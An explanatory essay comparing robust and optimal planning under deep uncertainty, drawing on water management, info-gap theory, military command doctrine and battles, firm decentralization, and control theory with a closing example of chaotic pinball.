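The strategies were adaptive, combining near-term decisions with guidance on how to change course later (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, 2019). The University of Colorado Boulder's *Colorado River Basin Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* describes work in which a computer generated thousands of operating policies for Lake Mead and retested them under many combinations of supply and demand. But the robust policies cut deliveries much more when the lake was low, so water users would receive less in dry periods.

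The river's current operating rules expire in 2026. To compare possible replacements, the Bureau simulated each one in 1,200 scenarios, according to the conservation group Western Resource Advocates. The scenarios combine 400 patterns of river flow, from wet to critically dry, with three starting levels for the reservoirs.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared robust strategies with optimal and precautionary ones on a small problem. A town beside a clear lake wants development, which adds phosphorus to the water. Above some concentration the lake suddenly turns cloudy, but nobody knows what that concentration is.

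ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, sets out the model and re-runs part of the comparison. Each year the lake keeps 20% of its phosphorus and gains about 0.10 from natural sources, plus whatever the town adds. When its phosphorus is above the threshold, it also recycles 0.25 a year. Even if the town stops polluting, phosphorus in a cloudy lake settles at about (0.10 + 0.25)/0.8 = 0.44, so the lake stays cloudy if the threshold is 0.3.

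The town gains 1 point for each unit of pollution it allows and loses 10 points for each year the lake is cloudy, with future points discounted at 3% a year. Nearby lakes suggest a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, probably around 0.8. If the town trusts this estimate completely, its optimal plan is strategy A, which starts with pollution of 0.31 and raises it by up to 0.027 a year. The cautious strategy G starts at 0.01, raises pollution by at most 0.01 a year and keeps about twice A's safety margin.

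| True threshold | Score of A | Score of G | Regret of the worse strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 (G) |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293.4 (A) |

These figures come from the exercise, whose author could not fully reproduce Lempert and Collins's results and estimated G's settings from a graph. The size of the difference still makes sense, because Strategy A raises the concentration from 0.125 to about 0.435 in its first year. If the threshold is 0.3, the town ruins the lake before it can learn from experience. Learning is slow in any case, because the town's readings of the threshold are accurate only when the lake is close to it.

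Lempert and Collins rate a strategy by z × (regret if the best estimate is right) + (1 − z) × (regret in the worst case), where z is the town's confidence in the estimate. At z = 1 this gives the strategy with the highest expected utility. At z = 0 the town considers only the worst case, as it would under a strict precautionary rule, and chooses G. If the threshold turns out to be 0.9, G scores less than half of what A would have. With only these two strategies, A is better when 293.4(1 − z) < 8.0z, so the town must be more than about 97% confident in its estimate (odds of about 37 to 1) to choose A. Under that estimate, the chance of a threshold below 0.4 is only about 0.2%, so the choice depends on whether the nearby lakes are a good guide to this one.

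A strategy between A and G can be better than either. Suppose a third strategy had a regret of 3 if the estimate is right and 40 in the worst case. It would be the best of the three at any odds between 8 to 1 and about 84 to 1. Lempert and Collins found that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. For example, a town that can only choose between heavy pollution and almost none has few ways to hedge.

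Lempert and Collins also tried two other definitions of robustness, performing acceptably over a wide range of futures and keeping options open. All three definitions led to similar strategies. In the exercise, which uses their cutoff of 12 for acceptable regret, strategy A fails if the threshold is below 0.6, while G passes at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.9. Later work on a similar lake, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, found that the strategy with the highest expected utility performed much worse on its objectives under deep uncertainty.

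### Info-gap theory and its critics

Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap decision theory* lets planners compare plans without probabilities or a list of futures. The planner starts from a best guess, sets a minimum acceptable result, and works out how wrong the guess can be before each plan falls short of that minimum. The planner then prefers the plan that tolerates the largest error (Ben-Haim, 2010).

For example, suppose a town uses a forecast of river flow to choose between a canal and wells. If the forecast is right, the canal supplies 100 units of water and the wells supply 80. For each percentage point by which the flow falls below the forecast, the canal supplies 2 fewer units and the wells supply 1 fewer.

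| Supply the town needs | Shortfall the canal tolerates | Shortfall the wells tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15% | 10% |
| 50 | 25% | 30% |

The town should choose the canal if it needs 70 units and the wells if it needs 50. A maximin planner who thinks the flow could fall short by 40% would choose the wells in both cases, because they would still supply 40 units and the canal only 20. But neither amount is enough for a town that needs 70. According to Ben-Haim, the main difference between the two approaches is that a maximin planner has to say how bad things could get, while an info-gap planner has to say what result is good enough.

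The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory is neither new nor suited to severe uncertainty. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* presents proofs that the theory's robustness measure is a simple case of Wald's maximin model, and argues that the measure is inherently local, meaning it examines only the neighborhood of the best guess.

A small example shows why this could matter. A quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the best guess is 50. Plan A works only if the true value is between 40 and 60. Plan B works everywhere except between 55 and 57. Under info-gap theory, A ranks higher because it tolerates an error of 10 in the guess, while B tolerates only 5. But B works across 98% of the range and A across 20%. If the guess is poor, which is when Ben-Haim recommends the method, B is the safer choice. An RDM analyst who sampled the whole range would see that B fails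 in far fewer cases.

Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't local, because the planner considers larger and larger errors, usually without limit, and never assumes that the guess is right. This reply doesn't resolve the example, because the search stops at a plan's first failure, so what happens at larger errors doesn't affect the result. The objection is much weaker when a plan only gets worse as the error grows, as the canal and the wells do. If the town needs 70 units, the canal succeeds in every case where the wells do and in some others, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are. Ben-Haim cites theorems showing that, under certain conditions, more robustness also means a higher chance of success, although that chance may still be very small.

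Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by assuming a suitable limit on the error. In that sense Sniedovich is right about the mathematics. But a planner still needs different information for each method, and a water company may know its legal minimum supply much better than it knows the worst possible drought.

### Robust by which measure?

RDM analysts can measure robustness by regret, by the worst score or by the share of futures in which a plan succeeds. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) tested how much the choice of measure matters. They ranked 72 plans for water supply in Adelaide over 125 scenarios, 19 policies for operating Lake Como in Italy over 28 scenarios, and 11 flood-protection plans for the Waas, an imaginary river modeled on a branch of the Rhine, over 3,000 scenarios. They then checked whether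 two measures ranked each pair of plans in the same order.

| Measures compared | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Waas damage | Waas casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Average score and worst score | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Largest regret and worst score | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Best score and worst score | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

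For Lake Como and the Waas, it made little difference whether the planner used the average score, the worst score or the largest regret. In Adelaide, the worst score ranked more than half of the pairs of plans differently from the other measures. Many Adelaide plans had a reliability of 0% in their worst scenario, meaning that supply never met demand, so they tied on the worst score but still differed on the other measures.

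Before choosing a measure, a planner can check whether every plan fails in the worst future. If so, that future doesn't help the planner choose between the plans. When the usual measures agree, as they mostly did for Lake Como and the Waas, the planner has less reason to worry about which one is correct.

### Robust satisficing or expected utility?

Some advocates of these methods make a philosophical claim as well as a practical one. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose *robust satisficing* as a standard of rationality when nobody knows the probabilities. The planner decides what outcome is good enough and picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

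Mogensen and Thorstad reconstruct the main argument for this standard. A policy that is optimal under a planner's best guess at the probabilities may be catastrophic under others that the evidence does not rule out, so optimising for the guess seems unwise. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence does not settle the probabilities for climate policy, but still advises governments to maximise expected value and to "do your best with probabilities and values".

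Broome's side can also reply that robust satisficers use probabilities without admitting it. Suppose policy X fails in half of dry futures and in no wet ones, while policy Y fails in a fifth of both kinds. If an analyst simulates 100 dry and 300 wet futures, X fails in 12.5% of them and Y in 20%, so X looks more robust. With 300 dry and 100 wet futures, X fails in 37.5% and Y in 20%, so Y looks more robust. The mix of futures affects the choice in the same way a probability of drought would.

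Mogensen and Thorstad take this worry seriously. Analysts sometimes count probability distributions instead of futures, but weighting the distributions amounts to giving each a probability, and Savage pointed out that the weighted distributions can then be combined into a single one. If a planner trusts the two advisers from the earlier example equally, their probabilities of 0.90 and 0.70 for the assumed conditions average to 0.80. At that probability, the robust plan scores 83.6 and the tuned plan 83.2.

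Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that a weight on a probability distribution might not be a probability that the distribution is true. If the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, no distribution in that range is the true one. They doubt that this will persuade everyone, because RDM analysts often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that true ones exist. The argument also doesn't apply to analysts who count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

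The two sides would often choose the same plan. Regret is measured from the best achievable score in a future, which does not depend on the plan the planner picks. The plan with the lowest average regret therefore has the highest average score, if both averages use the same weights. Lempert and Collins's rule leads to the same choice as expected utility for a Bayesian, a planner who puts a probability on every possibility, if that planner gives the town's estimate a probability of z. A Bayesian who allows a 3% chance that the nearby lakes are a poor guide and the threshold is 0.3 prefers G to A, as the robust planner does.

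Something similar is true of satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta had already shown in 1972 that their robustness criterion matches expected utility when every outcome is equally likely and utility is 1 for an acceptable outcome and 0 otherwise.

The two sides do choose differently in some cases. If the town is 100 to 1 confident in its estimate, A has an expected regret of 2.9 and G has 7.9, so the Bayesian picks A. A satisficer who accepts any regret up to 12 still picks G, because G stays within that limit at every threshold. A Bayesian who thought a ruined lake was three times as bad as the model assumes would also pick G, at any odds up to about 110 to 1. But Bayesians who can adjust the utilities after seeing the answer can justify almost any cautious choice, so the town has to decide how bad a cloudy lake is before it compares the strategies.

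Satisficing also has an advantage over rules that count how often a plan is the best one. Suppose a combined tax and subsidy is best under 60% of the plausible probability distributions, and a tax alone is best under 40%. If analysts split the combined policy into two versions with different subsidies, each may be best under only 30%, and the tax alone then ranks first. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which two similar candidates split the vote. Satisficing avoids the problem by counting the distributions under which each policy is good enough, since the two versions will be good enough under mostly the same distributions.

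This works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. RDM analysts usually define it by regret, so adding a new option can change which of the old ones pass, as in Chernoff's objection to minimax regret. Lempert and colleagues defend regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, particularly for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. They concede that voting methods without any such standard might do better still.

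The remaining difference is largely practical. A single Bayesian can average the advisers' probabilities, but seven states that share a river may not accept one set of probabilities, and RDM lets them look for a plan they can support for different reasons. Its search for failures can also lead planners to invent strategies that were not on the original list, whereas expected utility only ranks the options it is given. It is unknown whether RDM leads to better long-term decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the results of such plans are not yet visible, and that existing studies of RDM look at how decision-makers use and perceive its tools.

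## Do armies do better with detailed plans or with delegated initiative?

Armies, like water agencies, have to plan without reliable odds, but in battle they learn within days how a plan turned out. Officers have long argued over how much of a plan headquarters should fix in advance.

Under *detailed command*, headquarters tells each unit what to do, how and when. Under *mission command*, headquarters states the purpose and the limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The US Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012) treats these as the two basic concepts of command, and most armies use some of both.

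A detailed order might tell a battalion to cross the north bridge at 5:00 and reach the mill by 7:00. A mission order might tell it to keep enemy reinforcements out of the town until noon tomorrow without going beyond the railway. If the enemy blows up the bridge during the night, the first order is useless, but the second still gives the commander a goal.

### From Prussia to current doctrine

Mission command goes back to the reforms that Prussia began after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought commanders could not rely on any plan beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. His commanders received a goal, resources and a deadline, and worked out the tactics themselves. The Germans called this *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics") and wrote it into their regulations in 1888. Technology was one reason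 for the change. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, nineteenth-century armies had come to move too fast and over too great distances for one person to direct a battle.

American commanders sometimes worked the same way. In 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and left him free to do it "in your own way". The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Because the appropriate degree of control depends on the situation, the manual recommends tighter control for operations in which many units must act together, such as air assaults and river crossings, and looser control for a pursuit.

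The British version is similar. The Centre for Army Leadership (2024) lists unity of command, freedom of action, trust and mutual understanding among its principles, and adds that leaders should give subordinates the reason for a task. NATO's definition combines "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* criticizes this wording because subordinates carry out the orders in any army, including Russia's. Armies differ in whether subordinates also decide how to carry them out.

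Armies often fail to practise the delegated initiative that their doctrine calls for. According to the US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of the army's training command, said that many American soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere".

### Late orders and lost coordination

Suppose a report takes two hours to reach headquarters, the staff takes one hour to decide, and the new order takes three hours to reach the troops. The order then rests on information that is six hours old, while an officer on the spot can act within half an hour. If the situation changes at random, every T hours on average, and any change makes an order worthless, the chance that an order still fits after t hours is e^(−t/T).

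Headquarters can coordinate artillery, aircraft and neighboring units, so its action scores 100 if it still fits. The officer's own action scores 70.

| Average time between changes | Headquarters decides | Officer on the spot decides |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 88 | 69 |
| 24 hours | 78 | 69 |
| 6 hours | 37 | 64 |
| 3 hours | 14 | 59 |

In this imaginary case, headquarters does better when the situation changes less often than about every 15 hours. When little changes, delegation scores 19 points lower, which is the performance lost in exchange for robustness. When the situation changes every few hours, the orders from headquarters are usually out of date, while the officer's score falls only slightly.

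The balance also depends on how much coordination is worth. Troops acting on their own initiative might score only 20 if they cross a river without artillery, boats and bridging equipment arriving together. Headquarters then does better unless changes come more often than about every 3.4 hours. This is why the US Army makes an exception for river crossings.

Delegation works only if subordinates know the purpose well enough to depart from the plan without working against one another. In March 1945 the American VII Corps had to meet another army at Paderborn to surround the Ruhr, Germany's industrial center. German troops held Paderborn and killed the commander of the corps's leading division. The division resumed operations the next day, and the corps commander, General Collins, proposed meeting at Lippstadt instead. The two armies met there on April 1 and trapped nearly 350,000 soldiers.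 The corps issued only about two formal orders a month, which a newly assembled staff could not have relied on, but Collins's staff had served together almost continuously since before the invasion of France.

### Reserves, slack and branch plans

Commanders can also make a plan more robust with reserves, slack and branch plans. A *reserve* is a force held back without a task at the start. *Slack* is spare time or supplies, such as the extra hours that the US Army tells planners to allow for delays. A *branch plan* is an alternative that the staff prepares for a particular event, such as the loss of a bridge.

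Suppose a commander with six battalions can attack along two roads. The enemy holds one road weakly, but the commander does not know which, and breaking through there takes four battalions. If the commander sends three down each road, both attacks fail. Sending all six down one road succeeds half the time. If the commander sends two down each road and keeps two in reserve, the first attacks reveal the weak road, and the reserve brings the force there to four. The drawback is that a third of the force does nothing at first. Planners who spread out Pacific bases made a similar trade, giving up strategic value for readiness.

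A branch plan helps only against an event that someone foresaw. A reserve can respond to a wider range of surprises, but it has to arrive before the enemy closes the gap. If the reserve and the main attack depend on the same bridge, losing it can stop both, which is a common-cause failure.

### The Meuse, 1940

In May 1940 French commanders expected the main German attack in central Belgium and sent their best mobile troops there. They also rushed the Seventh Army, until then their main reserve, toward the Netherlands. This deployment suited their nominal model, but the main German force came through the Ardennes forest and reached the river Meuse at Sedan, where the French had mostly reservist divisions and little behind them.

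French doctrine called for a "methodical battle", in which senior commanders synchronized artillery and troops. According to the US Army, this doctrine assumed good communications and an equally deliberate enemy. On the evening of May 13, with German infantry already across the river, French commanders near Sedan decided to counterattack, but their troops did not advance until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing.

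German officers were expected to act without waiting for orders, but their army also relied on detailed planning. Tens of thousands of vehicles had to share a few forest roads, so staffs had drawn up exact march tables. Some officers ignored their assigned routes and risked blocking the whole movement. On the second morning, General von Kleist, who commanded the tank force, threatened offenders with the death penalty. Heinz Guderian, whose corps crossed at Sedan, later wrote that the orders for the crossing were largely those of an earlier war game with the times changed.

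After the crossing, initiative mattered more. Guderian pushed west, repeatedly ignored orders meant to reduce the risk, and offered to resign when Kleist wanted a short pause. Historians dispute how much of the victory came from such initiative and how much from French deployment, German air power and luck. Many now see the rapid advance as an improvised gamble that senior German commanders tried to slow down, not as a planned method of war. The advance left a long German flank exposed, and a strong French reserve might have broken through it. Delegation kept the attack going when the plan no longer fit events, but it also let one general take a risk that could have ruined the campaign.

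### A war game in 2002 and an invasion in 2022

Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American military exercise that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the commander of an unnamed enemy in the Persian Gulf. He set the aims and let his subordinates act without detailed instructions. His side expected the Americans to intercept radio messages, so it used motorcycle couriers and light signals. When the Americans demanded surrender, Van Riper's side struck first with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

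The organizers then restored the fleet and restricted what Van Riper's side could do. Van Riper complained that they had scripted the result. Officials answered that the exercise was meant to test new methods and that thousands of troops were waiting to carry out the rest of it. Critics dispute whether the simulation realistically modeled the ships' defenses and the couriers' speed. The attack showed that the American side had relied heavily on intercepting messages. Couriers are slower than radio, so they suit a force whose officers need few instructions. But this was a single trial, and striking first may have mattered as much as delegation.

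When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its planners appear to have expected the Ukrainian government to fall within days, and many Russian officers had learned only shortly beforehand that they were going to war. On the first day, helicopters landed troops at Hostomel airport near Kyiv to secure a runway for transport planes. Ukrainian forces counterattacked and damaged the runway, and the transports did not land. Russian columns then stalled on the roads north of the city, and by early April Russia had withdrawn from the area.

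Ukrainian and foreign observers credited Ukraine's early success to mission command, which they contrasted with Russia's rigid, centralized approach. But Russia had also attacked along several routes with too few infantry and supplies for a long fight, and Ukrainian artillery stopped many of the columns. Russian battalion commanders with more freedom would still have lacked fuel and troops. Ukraine's army also kept some Soviet habits, and its officers have since complained of micromanagement. The invasion is therefore stronger evidence against a plan with no fallback than for delegated command.

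### Messines and Belarus

Detailed command worked well at Messines, Belgium, in June 1917. The front had barely moved for more than two years, which gave General Herbert Plumer's staff time to locate German guns and miners time to dig tunnels under the German lines. On June 7 the British exploded 19 mines containing roughly 450 tonnes of explosive. Infantry who had rehearsed the attack then advanced behind shellfire that moved forward on a timetable, and they took the crest of the ridge within hours.

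Plumer limited the advance to objectives mostly within range of the British guns, giving up the chance of a deep breakthrough for a good chance of keeping the ridge. Small units still had some freedom, because new British tactics gave each platoon its own light machine gun and grenades to deal with surviving strongpoints. Historians dispute how many Germans the mines killed, and whether the British wasted the victory by waiting more than seven weeks before their next major attack in the area. The plan succeeded partly because the Germans responded slowly enough to give it time to work, and such slow responses were less common in mobile warfare.

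The Soviet summer offensive of 1944 in Belarus, Operation Bagration, began as a tightly planned attack. Staffs concentrated guns and tanks on narrow sectors and hid the preparations so well that the German high command expected the main blow further south and moved most of its tanks there. After the breakthrough, Soviet tank and cavalry groups drove far ahead of the infantry and had more freedom to choose their routes. Within two weeks they had taken Minsk. Most estimates of German losses in the offensive are between 300,000 and 450,000.

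Historians disagree about how much of this came from Soviet skill and how much from numbers. The attackers had more than twice as many soldiers and a much larger advantage in tanks and aircraft. With that advantage, they could probably have won with a worse plan. German commanders had less freedom than in 1940, because Hitler ordered several towns held as fortresses and refused to allow timely withdrawals. The German army therefore delegated more in the campaign it won than in the one it lost, but so much else had changed that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of command style.

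### Why battles are weak evidence

Writers who favor either method can find battles to support it. The US Army's manual mostly gives successful examples of initiative, although its account of 1940 also covers the damage that undisciplined officers caused. A fair test would also count the times a subordinate acted alone and lost a battalion, which armies have less reason to publish.

Many accounts also come from people with reputations to protect. Victorious armies tend to credit their own methods. The German army lost, but much of its reputation rests on its generals' memoirs and on studies that former German officers wrote for the US Army after 1945. These officers had reason to praise their own skill and blame Hitler for their defeats.

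Training is even harder to separate from doctrine. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* cites Martin van Creveld's argument that German units remained tactically superior at lower levels until late in the Second World War, even though the Allies were stronger strategically. If those units also had better-trained junior officers, they might have done better under detailed orders too. Commanders delegate more to people they trust, so good units receive more freedom. Someone comparing units afterwards could credit that freedom for results that came from the units' quality.

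### Firms in the 2008 recession

Studies of companies can use larger samples than studies of armies, and they can measure delegation before a crisis begins. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) examined whether manufacturers that gave plant managers more authority did better in the 2008 recession than centralized ones.

In their model, a crisis can favor either delegation or centralization, because it makes local knowledge more valuable but can also widen the conflict between managers and headquarters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a plant manager prefers a project that earns $10 million less than the best one. Headquarters can centralize by paying $1 million for oversight that catches a bad choice 80% of the time, which gains 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 − 1 = $1.4 million on average. If a crisis is so confusing that headquarters catches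 only 20% of bad choices, centralizing loses $0.4 million. But if the crisis also doubles the cost of a bad choice, centralizing gains $0.2 million.

In 2006 interviewers asked plant managers in ten countries how much they could invest without permission and who decided on new products, sales and hiring. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers did not know how the firms were performing. Aghion and colleagues then compared sales growth at 1,330 firms. A separate sample covered 8,800 American plants.

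In industries whose exports fell, sales dropped by 8.2% a year at the more decentralized firms and 11.8% at the more centralized ones. Over three years, those rates add up to losses of a little over a fifth and about 30%. The American gap was almost the same, at 3.5 percentage points. In industries whose exports did not fall, sales also dropped, but at about the same rate in both groups.

The gap seems to come mostly from turbulence. In the American data, decentralized plants did better where manufacturers added and dropped products faster. Once Aghion and colleagues accounted for this turnover, the effect of falling exports shrank by a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. Productivity followed a similar pattern to sales, so the decentralized firms did not simply keep up sales at the expense of efficiency. The gap closed after roughly five years, and in the American sample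 the centralized plants in the worst-hit industries recovered faster in 2012.

Firms chose their own structure, so this was not an experiment. But the two groups had grown at similar rates before the recession, and the result held when Aghion and colleagues compared plants within the same firm, which makes a hidden difference between firms a less likely explanation. The lack of a gap in the less affected industries also doesn't prove that delegation has no drawbacks. Firms that gained from central control had probably already adopted it, so a firm that copied its decentralized rivals might have done worse.

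The study supports one part of the argument for delegation in armies, that local knowledge is worth more when conditions change quickly. It provides much less evidence about coordination, because a plant manager who launches a product early doesn't risk being hit by friendly artillery, and recessions don't disrupt communications as combat can.

### Drones, networks and artificial intelligence

Drones and digital networks let headquarters see events and send orders almost at once, which weakens the main reason for delegating. Suppose a network cuts headquarters' delay in the earlier example from six hours to one. If the situation changes every six hours on average, headquarters now scores 85 and the officer on the spot scores 64. Headquarters does better unless the situation changes more often than about every 1.4 hours.

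Some officers drew this conclusion long ago. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a prediction from the 1990s that mission command would die with the last company commander without digital equipment. Ukraine has since introduced a system called Mission Control to monitor its large drone fleet. According to NextGen Defense, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said it would speed up decisions "without manual mode and intuition". Such a system can help headquarters send scarce drones where they are most useful without dictating how each crew flies them.

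Drones may also make the fighting faster. If the situation changes every hour on average, the officer on the spot does better again, 42 to 37, even with the faster network. The British Army briefing *In-Depth Briefing* argues that mission command is needed more when the battlefield is more dispersed and commanders are more isolated, but that this century has also brought new threats to it.

Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian military, warns in the Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* that live video tempts senior commanders to micromanage. A map can show where a company is, but not whether its commander has slept or its soldiers trust their new replacements. McDermott compares this with an episode from 1915, when the Russian officer Aleksandr Svechin received an order to hold a position hours after his regiment had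 begun to withdraw. Headquarters then reprimanded him for disobeying. A faster network would have shortened the delay, but headquarters still would not have known what state the regiment was in.

Networks also fail, often because an enemy attacks them. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* describes jamming in Ukraine that routinely cuts the links between drones and their operators. Russian forces also lost communications and some use of their drones when SpaceX curbed their unauthorized access to its satellite internet. Suppose that troops in the example with a one-hour delay and a change every six hours do nothing when the link is down. Headquarters then does better only if the link works more than about 76% of the time. An enemy who can choose when to jam the link will pick the worst moment, so the average share of time it works may overstate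 how useful it is.

Artificial intelligence could either strengthen or weaken the case for delegation. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose using it to condense reports sent up the chain of command and to give units in the field short, usable guidance. Junior officers would then know more and could decide more for themselves. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* also describes this potential, but warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation without checking it, especially under time pressure. If every unit relies on the same software, officers who appear to decide independently may all make the same mistake at once, and delegation would then protect much less against model error.

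These arguments are mostly forecasts, since no army has compared the two methods with current AI tools in a major war. Armies still have a practical reason to train for delegation, even if the network usually works. The US Army warns that subordinates who have not practiced mission command cannot take it up once an operation has begun. A force that has practiced it can follow headquarters while the link works and act alone when it fails. If the link works half the time, that force would average about 75 in the example, while one that waits for orders would average 42. The advantage shrinks as the link becomes more reliable, and the training takes time and money. The training also depends on senior officers letting subordinates make decisions in exercises, even when they could easily intervene.

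## Does greater intelligence make the cost of robustness disappear?

A faster network weakens the case for delegation because headquarters can decide on fresher information. Better data and more computing power also let planners in other fields rely more on their models. If a model became accurate enough, protecting against its errors might seem pointless, and a very intelligent planner could simply choose the optimal plan. The strongest evidence for this view comes from control theory.

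### Trusting a fitted model

Suppose engineers estimate a machine's equations from experiments. They can design the optimal controller as if the estimates were exact, which is called certainty equivalence. Under a robust method, they also work out how large the model error could be and look for a controller that keeps every machine within that range stable.

Dean and colleagues proved that the extra cost of their robust controller, compared with the controller that would be optimal for the real machine, is at most a constant times the model error ε. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht later proved that the extra cost under certainty equivalence is at most a constant times ε². Estimation errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, N, so the bound falls as 1/√N for the robust controller and as 1/N for certainty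 equivalence. A hundred times more data lowers the robust controller's bound tenfold and the certainty equivalence bound a hundredfold.

The square arises because cost is nearly flat around its minimum, as yield is around its maximum in the forest model. A slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong controller, and doubling the distance from the best controller roughly quadruples the extra cost.

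The constants in the next table are invented. The extra cost is set to ε for the robust controller and 20ε² for the certainty-equivalent controller, with ε = 1/√N.

| Measurements | Model error | Extra cost, robust | Extra cost, certainty equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

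The robust controller and the controller that trusts the model have the same cost at an error of 0.05. The robust controller does better with less data and worse with more. After a million measurements, its extra cost is 50 times that of the other controller, although both extra costs are tiny.

The table may understate the cost of certainty equivalence when data are scarce. Mania, Tu and Recht stress that they can guarantee a stable machine under certainty equivalence only when the error is much smaller than the robust method requires. An unstable machine has infinite cost, so the true figure for 25 measurements might be infinite instead of 0.8. In Doyle's plant with q = σ = 1, an actuator gain 5.6% too high destabilises the optimal controller. If the typical error in the estimated gain is 1/√N after N measurements, it takes about 320 measurements to reach 5.6%. With q = σ = 1000, the limit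 is 0.09%, which takes about 1.3 million measurements. In practice engineers would want several times more, since an estimate often misses by more than its typical error.

*Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* describes the same tradeoff for controllers that work from partial, noisy measurements. The robust design loses performance in proportion to the model error. Certainty equivalence loses less, but may fail to stabilise the machine when there is too little data.

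Engineers do not have to choose in advance between a robust controller and a certainty-equivalent one. Dean and colleagues also tested a robust method that requires only stability. Once the model error is small enough, the certainty-equivalent controller meets this requirement, so the method selects it. The performance lost to robustness therefore disappears as the data improve.

A controller can also learn while it runs, by adding small random pushes to its commands and refitting its model to the results. Mania, Tu and Recht show that with certainty equivalence the total extra cost over T steps grows roughly as √T, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work on robust controllers. Over a million steps, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

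These results come close to showing that knowledge removes the performance loss from robustness. But they concern linear systems that have fixed equations and that engineers can test as often as they like. The planner also needs an accurate estimate of its error. If it estimates an error of 0.01 when the true error is 0.2, it will switch to certainty equivalence too early.

### What more data can reduce

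Many planners face other kinds of uncertainty, and some of these respond much less to data.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Effect of much more data and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fixed quantity | Gain of an actuator | Error shrinks as 1/√N |
| Something missing from the model | A constraint that the modeler left out | None until someone thinks to test for it |
| Chaos | A bouncing pinball | Each tenfold better measurement adds the same short stretch of foresight |
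| Structural limit | Slow actuators on an unstable aircraft | None unless engineers change the system |
| Reacting opponent | An enemy who learns the plan | Uncertain, because the opponent learns too |

Intelligence helps more than raw data when a model is incomplete, because a better engineer thinks of more things to test. A cleverer controller hardly helps with a structural limit such as Bode's integral, which holds even for a perfect model. An opponent can overcome an advantage in skill by looking for weaknesses, as amateurs did when they beat Go programs that play far better than any professional.

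### How chaos limits foresight

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Its equations may be simple and contain no randomness, but a planner who knows the starting state only approximately will soon be unable to predict the system's state.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how fast a prediction error grows for a ball bouncing between three round bumpers. Each bumper has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between them is 5 cm. Suppose the predicted path is off by a small distance d. The angle of the bumper's surface then differs by at least d/R between the true and predicted points of impact. Reflection doubles this difference, so the two paths diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R. By the next bumper, they are at least 2L/R × d = 5d apart, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

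If the error grows by a factor g per step, the number of steps a planner can predict is

ln(largest tolerable error / starting error) / ln g

With g = 5 and a tolerable error of 2 cm, the ball's path remains predictable for the following number of bounces.

| Starting error | Bounces predicted |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| Size of an atom (about 0.0000001 mm) | 11.9 |

A measurement a million times more precise makes it possible to predict about 8.6 more bounces. Quantum mechanics limits further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom makes its speed less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. The calculation leaves out friction, slope and moving bumpers, which would make a real pinball machine harder to predict.

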